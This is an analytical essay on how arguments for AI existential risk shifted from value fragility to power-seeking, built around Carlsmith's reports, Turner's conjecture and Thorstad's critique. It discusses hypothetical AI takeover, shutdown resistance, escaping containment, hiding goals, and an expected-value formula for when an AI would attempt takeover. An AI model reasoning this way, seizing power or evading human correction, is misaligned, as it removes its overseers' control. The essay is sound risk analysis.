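The most careful account is Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written while he was at the Future of Humanity Institute. According to Adamczewski, the argument in *Superintelligence* treats misalignment as the source of the danger, assumes that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The jump explains how a single system could get far enough ahead of all the others to take over, why nobody could fix the problem by trial and error, and why people wouldn't see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

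Adamczewski then described two ways newer arguments had departed from this. Christiano and Grace dropped the sudden jump but kept misalignment as the problem. Other people had turned to dangers unrelated to misalignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that wears away what people value. He thought most of these arguments were less detailed than the old ones, and he wanted people to say which of them actually motivated their work.

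The shift Adamczewski documented was about how fast AI would improve and whether misalignment was the main worry, not a move from values to power. Writing about two months after Christiano's post, he summarized the view he attributed to Christiano and Grace as a concern that misaligned AI could cause human values to lose control of the future. That summary includes both values and power, and nothing suggests that he saw them as competing ideas.

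Dropping the sudden jump may still be connected to the shift toward power-seeking. The wrong-values argument starts from an AI so powerful that its goals settle the future, and a sudden jump easily explains how one could arise. Without the jump, a writer has to explain how AI systems would gain that much power while people are watching and many other systems exist. Influence-seeking is one explanation. Adamczewski doesn't draw this connection himself, and Grace's own interest in how fragile values are shows that someone can drop the jump without adopting the newer framing.

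In 2019 a longtime participant told Ngo that many of the supposedly newer arguments had appeared in early discussions, though perhaps nobody had later written them up clearly or emphasized them as much as the danger of AI systems that maximize a goal. Ngo, who warned that he was new to the field, replied that he saw less attention to AI that improves itself and more to what happens as developers use more computing power. He also saw more concern about getting an AI to adopt the goals its designers choose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about goals was already fading. He suggested three possible causes: new people had joined and disagreed with the founders, the founders had changed their minds, or the founders had always held all these views and only the emphasis had changed. A reader of Adamczewski made the related point that people who worried mainly about misuse had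 existed in 2010, but others had since begun to count them as part of the field.

In a footnote to his 2021 report, Carlsmith says that Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo think the arguments have shifted or drifted. He sees some of this in places, but says that for him and various others he knows, the basic thrust "has been pretty constant". He summarizes it as the idea that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives are problematic, might have default incentives to disempower humans.

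The footnote is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks. In it, Carlsmith is answering people who talked mostly about sudden jumps, which he says he doesn't consider essential to the argument. He isn't discussing whether power had replaced values. On the same page, he lists ways in which his report is unusual, including its emphasis on power-seeking rather than misalignment "more broadly". He can consistently believe that the core argument had stayed the same and that he was changing which part of it to stress. His summary does count against the stronger claim that the older writers cared about values *instead of* power, because he had followed the debate and remembered the argument as having been about power all along.

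### How far "displaced" is accurate

Power-seeking displaced the idea of value fragility much more than it displaced the idea of wrong goals. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky used fragility to explain why an AI with almost the right values would still be a disaster. Ngo, Carlsmith, DeepMind's researchers and Hadshar all still assume that something will be wrong with the AI's goals, but they explain the disaster by what the AI does to gain and keep power.

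The change also went further in some groups than in others. Between 2020 and 2022, safety researchers who write threat models came to treat power-seeking as the usual path to catastrophe, though they still saw bad goals as its cause. By 2024, academic philosophers were naming the argument itself after power-seeking. Writers closer to the original case changed much less. The first entry in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with humans failing to build systems whose goals are compatible with human welfare and values, then has those systems gain power, and ends with a future at odds with both welfare and values. Carlsmith himself returned to value fragility in 2024, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were still arguing in a 2025 book that training would give AI systems goals nobody intended.

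Ngo had already built his case around power in 2020, and Carlsmith had named the risk "power-seeking" by April 2021, so whatever led safety researchers to the newer framing must have been at work by then. Later developments could only have helped it spread.

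## How did Carlsmith's 2021 report make power-seeking the central idea?

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI. He departed from much of the older literature by focusing on power-seeking instead of misalignment in general, and by trying not to treat AI systems as maximizers of a utility function. He explains the first choice at some length but the second only in passing.

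### Why he chose power-seeking

Carlsmith's main reason for focusing on power-seeking is that people would find it much harder to stop an AI that seeks power. An AI that doesn't seek power may do a lot of damage, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why humans would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened everyone. A power-seeking AI would actively work against them, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. In a March 2022 talk for Harvard Effective Altruism, which he published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he compared dangerous AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it leaves the lab, whereas a crashed plane stays where it fell.

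This reason isn't one of the five usual explanations of the shift. It is closest to the idea that the argument from power-seeking works for almost any final goal. But that idea is about how much we can predict without knowing an AI's goals, while Carlsmith's point here is about how bad the harm could get and how hard it would be to undo.

His reason depends on people being able to see that something is wrong. In Christiano's story about measurable goals, people gradually lose that ability, so the harm could become permanent without any AI resisting correction. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, but he calls power-seeking "the most salient route" to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour and leaves other routes out of his estimate.

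Carlsmith lists his second choice, avoiding utility maximization, alongside his aim of answering objections that people had raised since the early work on AI risk. He doesn't argue against the model in detail, but his definition of planning doesn't require it. In his sense, an AI plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that promote its objectives, roughly as a person does when arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. Its objectives can be complicated or short-term, and they can change with the circumstances. The paperclip maximizer fits this definition, but so do many systems that are much less single-minded.

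The report is about AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware, which Carlsmith calls APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware"). Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Strategic awareness means having a good enough model of the world to work out what would happen if the system got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

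### From sharing values to not seeking power

Carlsmith bases his definitions on what an AI's designers intend, and treats whether AI is good for the world as a separate, larger question. He defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives and not from lack of skill, like an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He admits he has no rigorous way to tell problems with objectives from other problems.

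A system is "fully aligned" if it wouldn't behave in a misaligned way on any physically possible input. This includes absurdly unlikely ones, such as news that a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a lightning bolt have all hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. A system is "practically aligned" if it doesn't behave in a misaligned way on the inputs it will actually receive. Practical alignment is what ultimately matters, but it can depend on people predicting or controlling what the system encounters.

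Full alignment is a very demanding standard, but Yudkowsky had proposed an "omnipotence test" that is more demanding in an important way. To pass it, an AI would have to stay safe even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. Carlsmith asks only how a system would behave with the capabilities it actually has. He doubts there is a single answer to what he, or the Coca-Cola company, would do with unlimited power. An AI could therefore meet Carlsmith's standard even if its values would be disastrous under extreme optimization. But it would fail if some possible input led it to improve its own capabilities in a misaligned way.

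Carlsmith also drops the requirement that an AI share all of its designers' values. He points out that a house-cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's preferences about politics or romantic partners. An AI could be fully aligned if it shut itself down, or asked people for guidance, whenever it received an input its designers hadn't meant it to handle.

In a footnote to this passage, Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's 2015 TED talk. Bostrom argued that people shouldn't expect to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, so it would have to be safe even after it escaped. He thought this required an AI that is "fundamentally on our side because it shares our values", and he saw no way around this problem. While Bostrom wanted to make escape safe, Carlsmith counts trying to break out of a contained environment as an example of power-seeking, and wants to build systems that don't try to do it.

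Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Bostrom was talking about a superintelligence that nobody could contain, while Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability covers much weaker systems. It seems reasonable to trust a cleaning robot that doesn't share your politics, but less reasonable to trust a system that makes most of the important decisions in the world, even if it took none of that power for itself. Carlsmith treats keeping a system aligned while its designers make it more capable as a separate problem, so his definition doesn't address Bostrom's worry about what happens at the highest levels of capability.

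Christiano's idea of "intent alignment" falls between the two. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what a particular person wants, but it needn't want the same things itself. If it thinks you want apples, it will get you apples, and if it learns that you prefer oranges, it will switch. Carlsmith considers this a promising way to achieve full alignment, but he doesn't require it.

### The electrical grid

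Carlsmith then narrows the subject again, from misaligned behaviour to misaligned power-seeking. He imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but because of a problem with its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could badly harm the people of town B, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future, because the AI isn't trying to gain power or keep the power it has. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted when engineers tried to remove it from the grid.

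Carlsmith calls a system "fully PS-aligned" if it wouldn't engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and "practically PS-aligned" if it doesn't do so on the inputs it will actually receive. The grid AI, as he first describes it, is misaligned but gives no sign of being PS-misaligned. A defender of the power-seeking account therefore has to explain why more advanced systems with bad objectives would seek power when the grid AI doesn't.

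Carlsmith's explanation is a version of instrumental convergence. He claims that if an APS system is not fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour involves strategic planning towards problematic objectives, then by default we should expect it not to be fully PS-aligned either. He defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents achieve many kinds of objectives, so power is useful almost by definition. An AI that plans strategically could recognize this and act on it. He cites Alexander Turner's theorems as a formal version of the idea, but his own argument is informal.

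Whether an AI would seek power because power is useful is an empirical question. Carlsmith gives the example of a more advanced version of the grid AI that has strategic awareness but still plans to supply only town A. It might never consider plans that involve seeking power, or it might consider them and score them very low. Training might produce such a system, since developers would presumably penalize any power-seeking they could see. Carlsmith thinks this would be great news for safety, but he calls it "a delicate dance", because the AI would have to keep overlooking or rejecting something that is useful according to its own model of the world. He also says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Critics object, among other things, that most people don't try to seize power even though it would help them.

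The report's hypothesis is also weaker than it sounds. A system is less than fully PS-aligned if it would seek power in a misaligned way on even one possible input, and that input might never occur. The argument for catastrophe requires power-seeking on inputs that systems do encounter. In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith gave a stronger version that comes closer to what the argument requires, in which misaligned behaviour on some inputs "strongly" suggests misaligned power-seeking on those same inputs. This implies that a strategically aware grid AI would probably seek power during the same storms in which it cut off town B.

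### Six premises and an estimate

Carlsmith puts these ideas into an argument with six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. He gives each premise a credence, his estimate of how likely it is. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically have.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
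|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would be practically PS-aligned than ones that wouldn't be but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
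| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5% by 2070. If we assume that people can build APS systems by then, it rises to about 8%.

Carlsmith stops at 80% for the second premise because collections of specialized systems might do most useful work without strategic planning. He gives the third only 40%, partly because developers might eliminate a lot of power-seeking by training against it, and because ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. For the fourth, he expects people to see smaller failures first and to have strong reasons to prevent large ones, but he expects some developers to be reckless and doubts that countries will coordinate well. He puts the fifth below 50% because $1 trillion in damage, roughly what six Hurricane Katrinas would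 cause, is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone.

Carlsmith warns readers not to take his overall estimate too seriously. When he enters low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Arguments with many premises can also produce artificially low estimates, because someone reluctant to be confident about any premise will get a smaller number each time they add another. To check for this, he condensed the argument into three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is about 4.6%, close to the original figure, although he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and doesn't consider the check much of a safeguard.

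By the time of his talk in March 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%, and he added a note to the report in May saying so. He had become more worried, especially about premises two to five, but hadn't settled on new figures for them. The changes needn't have been large. Raising each of those four credences by just under a fifth of its value, for example from 40% to about 47%, would bring the total to 10%.

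Some researchers thought the estimate was too high, and others thought it was too low. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the argument and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about remedies, but thought the gap between their estimates was tiny compared with how uncertain they both were. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought this was much too low. Carlsmith said in his talk that some reviewers put the risk at 70% or 80% while others put it very low, and that the size of the disagreement disturbed him.

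Shah described the report as an investigation of "the typical argument" for existential risk from AI systems that optimize against humans. This suggests that Carlsmith mainly put a familiar argument into a form that let other people estimate the probability of each premise. In March 2023 he announced, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a version less than half as long for an Oxford University Press collection. Thorstad, one of that book's editors, kept the same six steps when he attacked the argument in a later paper.

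### Wrong goals as the cause

Carlsmith estimates the likelihood of power-seeking, but he still expects wrong goals to cause it. At the start of the report, he describes systems as seeking power "because of problems with their objectives", and the same phrase appears in the third and fourth premises. An AI with good objectives might also benefit from more power, but Carlsmith notes that its objectives could include which ways of getting power are acceptable. His explanation of why PS-alignment is difficult also begins with objectives. One problem he describes is goal misgeneralization, as when an AI learns to look for green arrows because one marked the exit of every maze it trained on.

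This change makes the risk easier to estimate. To estimate the chance that an AI will have the wrong values, you need some idea of which values are right and how far from them is too far. The debate over Grace's essay showed how hard it is to agree on how to measure that distance. With Carlsmith's premises, you can instead ask whether an AI would copy itself without permission, hide its goals from its developers or resist being shut down. These questions are still difficult, but people who disagree about ethics can often agree on what would count as an answer.

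Focusing on power-seeking also gives developers more ways to prevent a disaster. Carlsmith divides the task into making an AI whose objectives don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and then making sure it receives only those inputs. The larger the set, the less developers have to control what the AI encounters. They could also limit its capabilities, or give it objectives that extend only a few minutes into the future, so that it would gain little from accumulating power slowly. He considers none of these measures reliable, and short-term objectives would make an AI less useful for tasks such as running a company. But each measure could help even if the AI's values remained somewhat wrong. He also objects to treating alignment as mainly the task of writing down everything we value, because that may be a problem for only some methods of building AI.

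However, the estimate doesn't show how likely wrong goals are to lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith calls some version of instrumental convergence a key hypothesis behind much of the debate, but none of his six credences is for that hypothesis alone. His credence in the third premise combines his doubts about it with his doubts about whether developers can control an AI's objectives. Suppose, to simplify, that the third premise depended only on these two things. Someone who thought wrong goals were 80% likely, and that they would lead to power-seeking 50% of the time, would arrive at 40%. So would someone with the two numbers reversed, even though the first person should research why AI systems seek power and the second should research how they get their goals.

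In the report's abstract, the third premise is about "aligned" and "misaligned" systems, and the fourth adds that some misaligned systems will seek power. In the full version of the argument, the third premise is already about systems that would seek power. A reader of both could accept that perfect alignment is difficult, which is fairly easy to believe, and then treat this as accepting that power-seeking is difficult to prevent.

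The six premises also leave open how wrong the goals have to be. Thorstad describes one AI that cares far too little about whether humans lose control, and another that may care about this but values some other goal so strongly that achieving a feasible amount of it outweighs the harm. He calls the second case "rapid swamping". Both descriptions concern what the AI values, so we can't tell whether an AI would take power at humanity's expense just from knowing that its objectives have some problem.

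Values matter most directly in the sixth premise, which says that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that disempowerment would be less bad if the AI systems in charge created a good future, and he lists partial alignment as one possible reason to hope they would. If value is fragile, partial alignment is worth very little and his 95% credence in the premise looks reasonable. If Grace is right that an AI's errors might still leave us with something like a utopia, the premise is much less certain, and a credence of 50% would lower his overall estimate from about 5.1% to 2.7%. Carlsmith writes that he hasn't thought about this premise very much. He also skipped it in his talk, saying that people's disagreements rarely depend on it.

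## Can the argument do without saying what the AI wants?

If almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, a forecaster can expect trouble without predicting the AI's goal, and a philosopher doesn't have to settle which goals are good. The argument from value fragility requires both judgments, because it rests on a comparison between what an AI wants and what it ought to want. Power-seeking's independence from particular goals is therefore an obvious possible reason it became the central idea.

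Someone can leave open what people should want, or what the AI will want. Paul Christiano set aside much of the question about people in 2018, and Alexander Turner tried to set aside both in 2020.

### Setting ethics aside

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from figuring out which thing is right. An aligned AI might still misread an instruction or make a moral mistake, because "aligned" describes its motives, not its knowledge. Christiano preferred this narrow definition partly because he thought the problems it excludes were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques. He had previously used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI systems that share human values, including clarifying those values. The narrower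 definition, published a year before his post on influence-seeking, moved much of the study of human values out of the problem he considered most urgent.

Christiano's definition of intent alignment still relies on the idea of wanting. He concedes that the phrase "what H wants", where H is the person in charge, is even more problematic than "trying", and clarifying it is still part of the alignment problem. His definition also depends on what the AI is aiming at. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, his stereotypical bad case was an AI that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. Such an AI is misaligned because of its aim, whether or not it ever seeks power.

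### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In 2020 Turner, an AI researcher whose theorems Carlsmith cites, proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An optimal policy is the behavior that best achieves a goal. He was suggesting that the best way to achieve a goal people don't share usually involves taking control away from them.

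His definition of catastrophe lets him avoid listing what people value. Something is a catastrophe for you if it destroys your ability to get what you want, and an objective catastrophe if it does this to many agents with different goals. You can recognize a large asteroid strike as an objective catastrophe without knowing what any agent should want, because it stops people from pursuing their values, trout from surviving, and a machine that wants to build red cubes from building them.

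Turner quotes Yudkowsky's argument about boredom and accepts that human values are complicated and fragile. But he thinks people's *ability* to achieve their values is much sturdier. If they still have energy, time, resources and competence, they can recover from a setback and build a good future. He infers that humanity hasn't suffered a catastrophe as long as it still controls the future. He adds that an AI, unless it is evil, would have a reason to take that control only to gain power for its own goal. If both claims are true, people can concentrate on keeping power and work out their values later.

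Turner mentions several exceptions. An AI that can best achieve its goal by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An AI that values hurting people for its own sake is dangerous, but power-seeking isn't the reason. An AI that mismanages an electrical grid might set off a nuclear war without wanting power. He also considers only a single intelligent AI, leaving out the wider effects of many people deploying such systems.

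One reader noticed that the conjecture is ambiguous. Turner meant that *if* the best way to achieve a goal is catastrophic, the reason is usually power-seeking. But his sentence also seems to mean that unaligned goals usually lead to catastrophe. The weaker claim he intended could be true even if such catastrophes were very rare, so it can't support a prediction that one is likely.

Turner has since added a warning that the post treats reward functions as if they specified an AI's goals, which he considers a serious misconception. He now thinks that rewards shape an AI during training, but that the AI need not want the reward. If so, the conjecture doesn't automatically apply to trained systems.

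### One category for different failures

The idea of power-seeking also lets researchers group failures that have different causes. Thorstad describes a simulated agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

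The tomato agent is a case of specification gaming, which a better reward might have fixed, while the key collector is a case of goal misgeneralization, where more varied training might have helped. But money, computing power and freedom from interference could be useful to a very capable planner with either goal, so someone worried about power-seeking doesn't need to know which mistake the developers made. DeepMind's researchers relied on this in their 2022 classification of threat models, in which several technical causes lead to the same path to catastrophe.

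This may help explain why the idea took years to catch on after Bostrom set it out in 2012. In many thought experiments of that period, programmers wrote the goal down, so people could examine it for flaws. When developers train a system instead, they may not know what goal it has learned, so an argument that works for unknown goals becomes more useful. This is an inference from the timing, though. Carlsmith's stated reason for focusing on power-seeking in 2021 was that an AI that resisted people would be harder to stop.

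Neither the tomato agent nor the key collector sought power. Grouping them under power-seeking assumes that more capable systems with similar flaws would seek power, and defenders of the argument still have to show this.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they talk about instrumental convergence. Applied to power, they are:

- **Goal Realization:** Power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
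- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his 2012 definition, Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Several later definitions, including the one Bales and colleagues use, contain only Goal Realization, but the argument for catastrophe needs all three.

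Thorstad uses bank robbery to explain why Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization concerns one goal at a time, whereas an agent usually has several and won't always sacrifice the others to advance one. You therefore have to know what else an agent cares about to predict whether it will pursue power.

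An agent that pursues power might not pursue very much of it. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues money in a modest way. Far fewer people would seriously harm others to get rich, and very few try to rule the world. He thinks most people don't try partly because they expect to fail, but also because world domination doesn't appeal to them. To go that far, an AI would have to care so little about the consequences that it was willing to disempower humanity.

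How hard it is to get power matters too. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of wanting some good romance. Taking over the universe would help if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that it would be a ridiculous way to find a partner. Takeover is probably easier for an AI than for a person. Grace asks whether it is so much easier that it goes from "laughably unhelpful" to "obviously always the best move", and she considers this an empirical question about quantities.

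She also worries that the usual case for AI risk proves too much. You can replace "AI systems" with "corporations" and keep nearly all of it. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from human values, and more power would help achieve them. Corporations do seek power, and this causes real problems, but most people don't expect them to end civilization. A defender could reply that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over. These are good replies, but they rely on extra facts about the agent, so the argument about AI has to include the corresponding facts about AI.

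Grace's outline of the case also suggests that power-seeking hadn't fully replaced value fragility, at least among the people she talked to. She lists both the convergent incentive to control everything and the fragility of value as reasons an AI's goals would probably be disastrous. She based the outline on her reading and on many conversations in the AI risk community.

### Five factors in a decision to take over

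The best reply to Thorstad is that scruples restrain an agent much less when it has enormous power. Bank robbery is wrong partly because of how people have to do it. Someone with thousands of ways to get the money might find one that broke no law and hurt nobody they cared about, and their scruples wouldn't stop them from using it.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) develops a version of this reply but also explains its limits. Carlsmith compares an AI's favourite plan for taking over the world with its "best benign alternative", its favourite plan that doesn't involve taking over. Whether takeover is the rational choice for the AI depends on five factors. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) illustrates a slightly revised version with an employee who is thinking about hacking into her company's payment system.

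| Factor | For the AI | For the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover | How much it values the best benign alternative | How happy she is with her job and salary |
| Ambition | How much it values the situation after a successful takeover | How much she wants $10 million if she has to live under a false identity |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way | How much she dislikes lying and stealing |
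| Chance of success | How likely it thinks the plan is to work | About 50% |
| Aversion to failure | How much it dislikes trying and failing | How much she fears getting caught |

Knowing that the $10 million would be useful to the employee for many different purposes isn't enough to predict whether she will steal it. She probably won't if she loves her job and hates lying, but she might take the risk if she is bored and has no conscience.

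In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith uses these factors to ask what value fragility contributes to the case for AI risk. He considers its role in what an AI would do after taking over, in whether it would try to take over if this were extremely easy, and in whether it would try if this were hard.

### When takeover is easy

Suppose an AI can take over the world in many different ways, with almost no chance of failure. It then has little reason to worry about what happens if it fails. Its inhibitions also matter less, since it can look for a route they don't cover. For instance, if its developers have given it an aversion to lying, it might find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying by its own internal definition. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

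If an AI can take over without sacrifice or risk, its decision depends only on whether it would be at least slightly more satisfied afterward. Even if a world under human control already gave it 99% of what it could want, it would still have a reason to take over to get the last 1%. This is as close as the argument gets to working regardless of the AI's goals, and it doesn't require value to be fragile. Carlsmith notes that only very weak forms of instrumental convergence are necessary in this case.

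Carlsmith also recalls a version of Bostrom's paperclip story in which the AI only has to make one paperclip, but takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. He thinks this plan is silly in an instructive way, because it makes sense only if taking over the world has practically no downside for the AI.

The same reasoning could apply to a very virtuous superintelligence. It might find a way to take control that respected every law and moral rule it cared about, and then use its power to help people. Some virtuous agents would refuse to rule, however gently they could take control, because they value fairness, legitimacy and pluralism. But their refusal again depends on what they value. Yudkowsky's most ambitious solution to the alignment problem, an AI that wants what people would want after idealized reflection, would also end with a machine running the future.

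If good and bad superintelligences would both take over, we can't infer from takeover alone that the future will be bad. To conclude that takeover would be a catastrophe, we also need a claim about what the AI would do with its power, and Carlsmith thinks this is where value fragility fits most naturally. If slightly wrong values lead to a nearly worthless future under extreme optimization, then almost any superintelligence that takes over will ruin the future.

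This last step depends on ethics as well as on the AI's goals. Thorstad points out that some philosophers would deny that a future without humanity is a catastrophe. They might think that creating more happy people doesn't make the world better, or that our successors could be wiser and more numerous than us. Carlsmith notes that people who care mainly about preventing suffering are less troubled than others by a universe full of paperclips. You could avoid these disputes by saying that losing control is terrible in itself, whatever the AI does afterwards, but that is also an ethical position, though one many people would accept.

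### When takeover is hard

If takeover might fail, or if the AI has only a few ways to attempt it, all five factors matter again. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the AI's values. Let *B* be the value that the AI places on its best benign alternative, *T* the value of the situation after a successful takeover, *I* the cost of violating its inhibitions on the way there, *F* the value of failing, and *p* its chance of success. An AI that maximizes expected value will attempt a takeover if:

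*p* × (*T* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

Carlsmith assumes the AI reasons roughly this way, though he doesn't think the assumption is obviously true. The table uses invented numbers and sets *T* at 100.

| Value of benign alternative (*B*) | Inhibition (*I*) | Value of failure (*F*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | more than 99% |
| 99 | 0 | −100 | more than 99.5% |
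| 99 | 2 | 0 | no chance is high enough |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | more than 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | slightly more than 1% |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | more than 50.5% |

An AI that already gets 99% of what it wants will attempt a takeover only if success is nearly certain. Even a slight inhibition will stop it, unless it can find a route that avoids the inhibition. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the AI with one paperclip. If trying to take over the world to double-check had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, it would look much less attractive.

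An AI that gets only 1% of what it wants will attempt a takeover even at terrible odds, and the same inhibition makes almost no difference to it. A strong aversion to failure does help, but the AI would still make the attempt if its chances were slightly better than even. Both AIs would find power useful, but they behave differently because one is nearly content with a world that humans run and the other gets almost nothing from it.

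Value fragility can explain why an AI might get almost nothing from a future that humans control. People usually worry that humans would dislike what an AI did with the universe, but if value is fragile, an AI may also dislike what humans would do with it once they had superintelligent help. A paperclip maximizer would value human flourishing as little as we would value a universe of paperclips. Each side would then see the other's victory as the loss of nearly everything, so the AI might attempt a takeover even if it had only a small chance of success. Fragility can therefore help explain power-seeking when takeover is hard, although much of the newer argument's appeal was that it seemed to make fragility unnecessary.

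Carlsmith mentions several ways the conflict could be milder. Humans might never optimize the universe very hard, or many groups with different values might share control of it. An AI that needed other AIs' help to take over would have to share the result with them. An AI might also care about things a takeover would disrupt, such as finishing its current task or following instructions. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would make them more certain to get the paperclip, but it would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and construction, so they would probably stay.

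It also matters what the AI would be taking over. You might like to rule a peaceful and flourishing kingdom if someone offered it to you, but you might feel differently if you could only conquer it by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

People could make a takeover less attractive to an AI by promising it some of what it wants in return for cooperation. This works only if the AI believes them and they have something it wants, so they would need to know a fair amount about its values.

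Readers who discussed *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* soon came back to what the AI wants. One commenter was less worried about violent takeover because an AI could sell its labour, get rich and buy a huge number of paperclips. War, he argued, would be costly and risky, and other AIs would have their own reasons to resist. He added that almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. Another participant replied that lawful behaviour might not be safe, because AIs could invent an ideology so persuasive that people voluntarily starved to feed a growing robot economy, or get politicians to legalize factories that boil the oceans.

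A third commenter expected a dangerous AI to see almost no value in the best benign alternative, because its values would barely overlap with ours and people wouldn't manage to commit in advance to sharing the future with it. If he is right, the AI belongs in the bottom half of the table and the situation is very dangerous. But his pessimism comes from a prediction about what the AI would want.

### How much of the argument is goal-agnostic?

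Even the claim that power is useful to an AI requires some assumptions about its goals. Carlsmith lists two. The AI must care at least partly about the outcomes it causes in the world, and it must care about them over a long enough period to take power and then use it. If you ask an AI to fetch coffee within five minutes, and it can't take over the world in that time, world domination is no use to it. Grace similarly notes that a person who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game accumulating resources to invest in better chess.

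A very wide range of goals fits these assumptions, and companies have reasons to build systems that meet them. A company that wants an AI to run a business needs it to care about results over months or years, but not about the entire future of the universe. Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments because they often rely on an AI caring about that entire future.

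A defender might argue that an AI will probably have a goal that favours takeover because *most* goals meeting these conditions do, but this argument also needs a claim about what training does. Carlsmith uses a comparison he heard from Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is a bad reason to think a particular car won't work, because engineers chose the arrangement. Similarly, the number of possible goals that favour takeover matters less if developers can select the goals they want. Some people think developers can't select them well enough, and Carlsmith regards this as an open empirical question.

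Defenders can also reply that Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's 2021 argument needs only *some* deployed systems to seek power on a large scale. If a single successful takeover would be permanent, a few AIs out of many with a dangerous combination of low satisfaction, high ambition and weak inhibitions might be enough. This is probably the strongest reply for cases where takeover is hard. But defenders who give it have to explain which combinations are dangerous and how likely training is to produce them, so the argument is no longer goal-agnostic.

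In 2025, Carlsmith admitted that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He now thinks an AI's decision to seek power depends on all its options and motives together, so showing that one part of its motivation gives it some incentive to do so isn't enough. Similarly, under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad builds on Gallow's work to argue that deriving dangerous power-seeking takes more than minimal assumptions about what AI systems are like and what motivates them. Carlsmith is much more worried about AI than Thorstad, so their agreement is good evidence that the argument is incomplete without such assumptions.

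The argument's first step, the claim that power is useful for most goals, therefore doesn't require saying what the AI wants. The prediction that an AI will take over can leave this out only if takeover has almost no downside for the AI, and the claim that the result would be bad always requires it.

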